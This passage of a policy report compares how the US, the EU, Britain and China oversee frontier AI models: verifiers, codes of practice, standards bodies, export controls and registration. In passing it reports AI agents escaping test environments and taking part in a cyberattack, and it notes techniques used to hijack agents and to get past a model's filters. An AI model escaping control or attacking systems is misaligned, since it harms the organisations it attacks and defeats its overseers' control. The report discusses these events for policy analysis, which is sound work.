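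Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, worries most about a shortage of verifiers. It imagines a market in which only three firms qualify and a lab waits nine months for an appointment, so that the wait has the effect of a ban. The newsletter concedes that a start-up would not need a verifier. Birch would need one within 90 days of crossing both upper thresholds, and would then compete for a place with labs that had worked with the same verifiers for years. However, the bill does not require Birch to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model, so a shortage would delay oversight more than products.

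Other critics want government to have a larger role. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter most for tests related to biological and cyber weapons, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. The bill lets a verifier subcontract some work to specialists but does not provide for clearances.

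The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the sponsors were still negotiating its central terms as December began. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats may prefer to write a stronger bill. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, rejects any federal law that stops states from going further and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would normally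 need four Republican votes, and far more to override a veto. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

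## The European Union: a regulator, a code of practice and standards bodies

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to order a lab to correct weak safeguards before an emergency. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers any company offering its models in the EU, wherever it is based. Representative Trahan wants American officials to have the same power.

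### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act uses a method the EU has applied to manufactured goods since 1985. Legislators pass broad "essential requirements", for example that a lift must not fall, and leave engineers to work out the details. The Act applies this method most directly to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls part of a medical device.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All developers of these models must document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also control "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these developers.

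| | High-risk systems | Most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What legislators require | Risk management, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy and security | Testing, control of systemic risks, incident reports and security |
| Who writes the detail | CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies | Independent experts, in a code of practice |
| Who checks | Usually the company itself, sometimes a private certifier | The company and outside evaluators, then the AI Office |
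| Who pays the checker | The company | The company pays any evaluator that charges; taxpayers fund the AI Office |
| Who can stop the product | National authorities, in most cases | The Commission |
| Where a company can appeal | Usually national courts | The EU's courts in Luxembourg |
| When the rules apply | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with penalties since August 2026 |

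The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so companies with high-risk systems will look for one in the standards. For the most capable models, each lab proposes its own risk limit, which the AI Office can reject.

### The code of practice

The Act's extra duties for the most capable models take up only about a page. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code of practice that would spell them out. The experts published three drafts and took comments from roughly 1,000 participants, including labs, academics, publishers and campaign groups. The labs also had separate workshops with the drafters, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

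Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is only for the most capable ones. A lab that signs it promises four main things:

1. It writes a framework that sets levels of risk and says which levels it will accept. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
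2. It tests each model before release. Independent evaluators must normally test it too, unless the lab can show that the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or has searched and found nobody qualified.
3. It sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable.
4. It reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

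Suppose the lab with the flaw-finding model again sets its limit at 70 per cent of the test programs, and the model breaks into 60 per cent. Under California's law, officials could only check that the lab had kept to its limit. The AI Office would receive the lab's reasons for the limit and could find them inadequate. It could then order the lab to reduce the risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. A public body would therefore make the final decision on how much risk is acceptable, but it would decide case by case, without publishing a figure that labs could use in planning.

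About 25 companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The first list of signatories included no Chinese lab. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Fourteen months later, Meta signed the White House Accord.

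A company that refuses to sign the code must still show that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way, and it may face more questions from the AI Office. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, finds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or met its three chapters by other means. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

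However, signing the code doesn't guarantee that a lab will be found to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, notes that only a harmonised standard gives a company a legal presumption that it has obeyed the law. The Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, order a lab to reduce risks and take a model off the EU market. It can fine a lab up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it prefers to start with technical talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its "first tool of choice". Procedural rules in force since 10 August, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's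 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover how a lab must give access to a model and how the Office selects independent experts. Before any fine, the lab can see the file and answer the preliminary findings. Afterwards, the lab can ask the EU's courts to cancel the fine or change the amount.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

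In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, and on 6 November it sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In the new questions, the Commission asks how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)). The duty to report evidently didn't give the Commission a reliable count, and California had needed a subpoena to get a fuller count from OpenAI.

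Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes?

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether this exemption covers models that escape during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

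That is a broad reading, because an escaped agent hasn't been offered to anyone. Bloomberg's sources describe another possible argument, that the incidents show the labs failed to assess risk during internal research. This would be harder to argue about the unreleased research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack than about a model already sold in Europe, whose risks the lab must keep controlling after release. If the courts side with the labs, the EU's only dedicated AI regulator will have little power over the kind of accident that worried people most in 2026.

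#### Who can alert the regulator

The AI Office has opened a complaints tool, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. A hospital that was attacked by the model but builds no products on it could write to the Commission, but neither channel is meant for such complaints. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously, and this option would probably cover an evaluator working under contract.

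Several European nonprofits and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what the labs themselves declare. They want the EU to become able to verify claims about computing power and test results, Uuk reports. The Office can get some help with this from a panel of 60 independent experts and from its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

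### How a harmonised standard gets its legal force

For high-risk systems, the standards bodies do the work that the code's drafters did for general-purpose models. By December 2026 only one of their standards had become a harmonised standard under the Act. It is EN 18286, on the quality management system a company needs to keep its AI products within the law. It went through these steps:

1. **Request.** In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. It revised the request in 2025 to match the final text of the Act.
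2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, wrote the text. Commission officials attended as observers and advised on the law, but could not draft or vote.
3. **Comment and vote.** National standards bodies circulated the draft, collected comments and voted. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
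4. **Review.** The Commission compared the result with the Act and with its own request. It could have refused to accept the standard.
5. **Publication.** In October 2026 the Commission published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. **Presumption of conformity.** Authorities now have to presume that a company following EN 18286 meets the Act's requirement for a quality management system, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains.

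If an authority thinks a company that follows the standard has still broken a requirement the standard covers, the authority has to show why. A company can prove compliance without using the standard, but it then bears the cost and the uncertainty. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a standard addresses, so an authority cannot tell from a company's compliance with EN 18286 whether its hiring tool discriminates.

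For some products, standards also determine who does the checking. A company selling face-recognition software can assess its own product if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise, it must hire a certifier.

A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The European Commission's review is substantive. In a February 2026 reply to an official inquiry, the Commission explained that it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as a substitute for the quality management standard. It found that the ISO standard used "risk" in a different sense from the Act and did not share the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and rights.

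### Who writes the standards and who votes

Experts write a standard in small working groups and try to agree without a vote. A national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, chooses most of them, usually from people whose employers can spare them. The national bodies then vote, and a European standard passes if it gets at least 55 per cent of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting.

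ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, work in a similar way but give each country one vote. An international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the countries taking an active part in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it.

Four European groups, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, can take part in JTC 21 but can't vote on the final text. The EU gives the consumer group, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade unions' group €366,000. The groups still have some influence. The small-business group chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC helped with the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

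The extent of industry's influence is hard to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission answered that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, but admitted that it held no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person, and a code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliations without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients because an "independent" might be a consultant whose clients include large AI companies.

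The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She still pressed for more openness, as the title of the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that the two bodies announced measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. One was to publish a standard as soon as it passed the vote at the comment stage, without the usual second vote. This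 saved months but gave national bodies one less chance to block a text. A year later, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026 and gave late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models, so the AI Office could start enforcing them on time.

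If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption. In its February reply, it said it had no plan to do so yet and might issue guidance instead. Because the committees were late, job applicants rejected by a biased program will wait more than a year longer for the Act's protection.

### Committees that decide questions of rights

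Many legal scholars object to relying on standards bodies even when the standards arrive on time. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do the real rule-making. Those bodies had little experience of fundamental rights, consumer groups lacked the resources to take part fully, and the European Parliament could not veto a standard.

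The EU's AI Act tells companies to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, but doesn't say what counts as bias. Suppose a larger share of the men than of the women applying for a job have the required experience. A hiring program that treats equally experienced applicants alike will recommend a larger share of the men. One that recommends equal shares of men and women will have to treat some equally experienced applicants differently. If a standard settles which of these programs is biased, a company that follows the standard can presume that it has met the requirement.

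In its checklist, the Commission tells the drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements, but also to write clearly enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard on bias can hardly do both, because it will either define unfairness, which interprets the law, or leave companies to choose the definition that suits them.

#### What the courts have decided

Defenders of the system can reply that harmonised standards are no longer purely private rules, because the EU's highest court treats them as part of EU law. It did so in a case about a youth centre in Dublin, whose floors and ceilings cracked after it was built with crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder, James Elliott Construction, spent more than €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme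 Court asked whether the European court could interpret that standard.

In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard. A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested and monitored the work, and the standard gained its legal effect when the Commission published a reference to it. The Court also ruled that the standard did not bind the Irish judges in deciding what the contract required.

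In the second case, two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly for toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright and sales. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the nonprofits, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if standards are law, the public should also be able to see how committees write them. The Commission counters that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but outsiders can't see which companies argued for its definition of bias.

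The case law addresses part of the democratic objection because it makes a public body responsible for the result, much as the SEC must answer for FINRA's rules, and lets judges decide what a standard means. But it may strengthen the rest of the objection, since the more firmly the Court treats standards as law, the stranger it seems for anonymous experts to write them. Where a standard would have to define discrimination, the Commission could write that part itself as a common specification and take the political blame for it.

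### The PIP breast implants

The EU's certifiers, called notified bodies, are mostly private organisations that governments approve to check risky products. They raise a different problem, because the manufacturer chooses and pays them.

The worst failure of this system involved a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 but always announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants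 it sold.

In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants, the French regulator inspected the factory and found the industrial silicone. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

One of them, a German woman named Elisabeth Schmitt, took her case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that EU law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected her claim, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

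Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew of PIP's fraud and kept quiet to keep a client. Its task was mainly to check PIP's design documents and quality system, which a dishonest company can keep in order. The manufacturer paying the certifier still matters, because a certifier that did more than the law required would have cost more than its rivals and annoyed its customers.

The EU began to tighten the rules in 2013 and replaced them with a Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021:

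- Notified bodies must inspect each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years, and test samples of its products.
- As a rule, the same lead auditor may not audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- National authorities no longer approve notified bodies alone. Experts from the Commission and other member states take part in the assessment.

The surprise inspections resemble the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment, except that the manufacturer's own certifier carries them out. The EU did not adopt that experiment's central fund or random assignment of auditors.

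The AI Act relies on the same kind of certifier for AI in medical devices and for some face-recognition systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first AI standard as a set of requirements for a quality management system. TÜV Rheinland was also checking a quality management system at PIP. A certifier that checked only that system could approve a company that follows excellent procedures but makes a dangerous product.

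Stricter supervision also slowed certification. Many notified bodies left the medical device market or took years to qualify under the new regulation, and manufacturers waited a year or more for certificates. In 2023 EU legislators let many older devices stay on sale until 2027 or 2028, because there were too few approved notified bodies to check them in time.

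## Direct government control of AI models

The European Commission leaves most checking of AI models to companies and certifiers, and it has not yet used its power to take a model off the market. Britain and the United States have no comparable AI law, but both employ government scientists who test frontier models before release. In June 2026, the US government also forced two models offline worldwide, using a law Congress wrote to regulate exports.

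### Two testing institutes without legal powers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test whether models can help people hack computers or make chemical and biological weapons, whether models could escape human control, and how easily users can get around safeguards. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. Accenture plans to invest an average of more than twice that amount each year in embedded evaluation.

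The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), CAISI focuses on national security risks and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have given it $100 million a year, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026).

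Neither institute can order a lab to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. They don't need an agreement with the lab to test a model that anyone can download, and CAISI has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Government testers' findings can lead a company to change its product. In 2025, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer and logs in to websites for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one working day, but it had already released the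 agent and was not required to act on the report.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump rejected a draft order on reviewing frontier models hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that the draft gave the government 90 days to test a model, which industry leaders said would slow American companies in their race with China.

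Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme:

1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
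3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

A developer would struggle to dispute the first decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the tests are secret and that officials share results only "as appropriate". The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The order's wording is narrower than the White House's later description of it as a ban on mandatory licensing. The section on frontier models doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, and a later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

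### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had filters to block that ability. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend software could use it. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

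At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using two of its models without an export licence. The restriction applied even to those working at Anthropic's own offices. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account of the government's side, in which officials believed the method could make a cyberweapon work, asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic's conduct had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

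Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company thought the method consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they involved public models that others could check.

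Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the settlement. The company worked with the government to train a new filter that stopped Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Officials let a set of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought more highly of the original safeguards than did the officials who imposed the controls.

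### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also changed a release that month, but at the government's request rather than under an order. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners had access while CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal mentions OpenAI's significant changes before release, but the known ones concern who could use the model and when.

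OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It also said Sol had not crossed the company's critical threshold for hacking. Both labs considered the government's measures excessive for the problems officials had identified.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for any foreign user | Asked for a limited release to cleared customers |
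| Legal authority | Export control law | None |
| Notice | The letter took effect at once, though officials say they had first asked for a fix | Talks before the launch |
| Route of appeal | Within the Commerce Department, then court on narrow grounds | None, because there was no formal decision |
| Duration | 18 days until officials lifted the controls on Fable | 13 days until general release |

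When reporters learned that OpenAI could release the model widely, a White House official said that permission was not "required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab disagreed and called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime".

The public launch was on 9 July, at about the time of the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack, in which Sol took part. Almost two weeks of federal evaluation had not prevented the escape. The June scheme covered which outsiders could use a model and when, but the escape happened inside the lab.

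### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

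Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law reached that far. One rule officials cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. The rules also require an export. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count, but a customer only sends a question and gets an answer. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, though it has said in other cases that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as an export.

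Rozenshtein finds the department's position at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But this argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law was enough.

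Anthropic could have applied for licences or appealed to Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of export controls, who defended the letter before Congress in July. The export control statute excludes most decisions made under it from ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before officials lifted the controls.

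### Amodei's aviation-style regulator

Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a process in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if built badly. He wanted mandatory outside testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration could then block or reverse a release. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws because he feared that early rules would miss the real risks.

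In a more detailed framework, Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It offers legislators several options for enforcement. With the strictest limits on the agency, the case of the flaw-finding model would run like this:

1. The lab publishes its test results and a risk report, and an independent evaluator reviews them.
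2. The evaluator concludes that the released model still poses a significant risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, despite its safeguards.
3. The agency asks a court to fine the lab, stop it from releasing further models until it fixes the problem or, in an extreme case, restrict the use of this one.
4. If catastrophe is imminent, the agency can act first, but its measures lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

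These limits would have prevented anything like the June letter, but they would also make the agency much weaker than the comparison with aviation implies. It couldn't act on its own assessment of a model, so a lenient evaluator could leave it unable to do much beyond questioning that evaluator's qualifications or access. The agency would also mostly respond to the danger of models that labs had already released, whereas an airliner needs approval before it carries passengers.

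Amodei's November 2026 plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* gives the government an earlier role. It combines compulsory risk assessments and outside testing with evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and evaluators could study the model in the meantime. Amodei opposes a general pause.

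The waiting period would deal with dangers inside the lab, which the June scheme ignored. But officials would have to define a "much stronger" model and decide what counts as helping, since a lab's programmers might use the model to fix a few lines of training code. Officials would probably need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether the lab was complying.

#### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

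Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Sacks had already accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his view, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to obtain rules that suit it. Terry (2026) also reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside his company.

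Anthropic can point in reply to its framework, which would exempt small developers, require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and let labs challenge the agency's decisions in court. A waiting period might also set back the leading lab most, because rivals with weaker models could keep working while it waited.

This only partly answers the charge. A new lab with no customers that spent $1 billion of investors' money in a year would have the same duties as Anthropic, which already has staff who work with evaluators. Whether the rules would protect Anthropic depends less on its motives than on the thresholds and the cost of testing, both of which legislators could change.

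### Gottheimer's government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that private testers can replace government review and wants a government agency to conduct mandatory reviews of the most advanced models, according to Amuse on X. Government reviewers would not risk losing clients, as the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would. How far they could protect the public would depend on whether they could block a model's release as well as study the model.

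OpenAI has proposed a compulsory review in which CAISI would evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's staffing. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines, and labs would release models before it had finished testing them. But the institute thinks that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster than building a private market from nothing.

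### China's registration system

In China, a company must register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a category that covers most chatbots, before offering it to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, the company assesses the service's security and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose officials can test the service themselves. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services.

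A national standards committee, TC260, writes the tests, including the refusal rates that Hadfield and Clark describe. Companies and universities help draft them, but the state directs the committee. The tests mainly concern what a model says. Their first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass the tests and still be dangerously good at finding software flaws. TC260 published a broader framework in 2025 that covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it isn't binding.

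State-backed laboratories study severe risks from AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests frontier models for these risks and in 2025 helped write a framework for managing them. It also develops its own models, so it competes with other developers as well as testing models.

A company that disagrees with the CAC can ask for an official review or sue, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and the CAC is also a Party office. An independent evaluator has much less room to contradict the CAC in public than METR has to criticise Anthropic. Objections have more effect before a rule is final. A draft of the 2023 rules would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, and given companies three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. After companies and academics criticised the draft, the CAC and six other government bodies issued a softer version that exempted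 models not offered to the public. An accident like OpenAI's in July would therefore fall outside the registration rules.

Even this regulator can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, argues that broad access makes AI more secure, and he released his latest model for anyone to copy, according to TechCentral.

### Speed, expertise and restraint

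Only a state can keep a model off the market against its developer's wishes and also block the models of rivals that never signed a pledge. It can also force a lab to admit inspectors, and it can prosecute managers who lie to them.

A government can act quickly once it decides to. The June letter came three days after the models' release, sooner than most auditors could have finished a report. But part of that speed came from leaving out checks. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Creating a better procedure takes much longer because Congress has to agree on it.

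The shortage of expertise is harder to fix. Hatheway notes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the models itself, he said that was CAISI's job. The officials with the power to stop a model therefore depended on a small institute elsewhere in the department, or on a warning from a company such as Amazon, which is a customer, supplier and investor in the industry.

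Doubts about the government's restraint arose mainly because it had treated Anthropic differently from its rivals. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Officials placed no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. But officials also held back OpenAI's next model and may have believed that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, so the difference in treatment does not prove retaliation. Still, without published criteria, Anthropic could not show that it had met the same standard as other companies.

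The threat of another letter also pressures labs to accept voluntary review. Kessler warned that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if labs didn't follow the June scheme. The R Street Institute expects later administrations to use export controls in the same way against any company that becomes inconvenient. It also thinks foreign governments will try to depend less on American models. British government testers had helped check Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the letter made no exception for allies.

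A government can also be too restrained. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI". By September the administration was endorsing what Trump called self-policing, which Crowell & Moring describe as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Without a law specifying when officials must act, a dangerous model might stay on the market because the White House had changed its position on regulation.

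## Older mixed systems: nuclear power, aviation and financial audit

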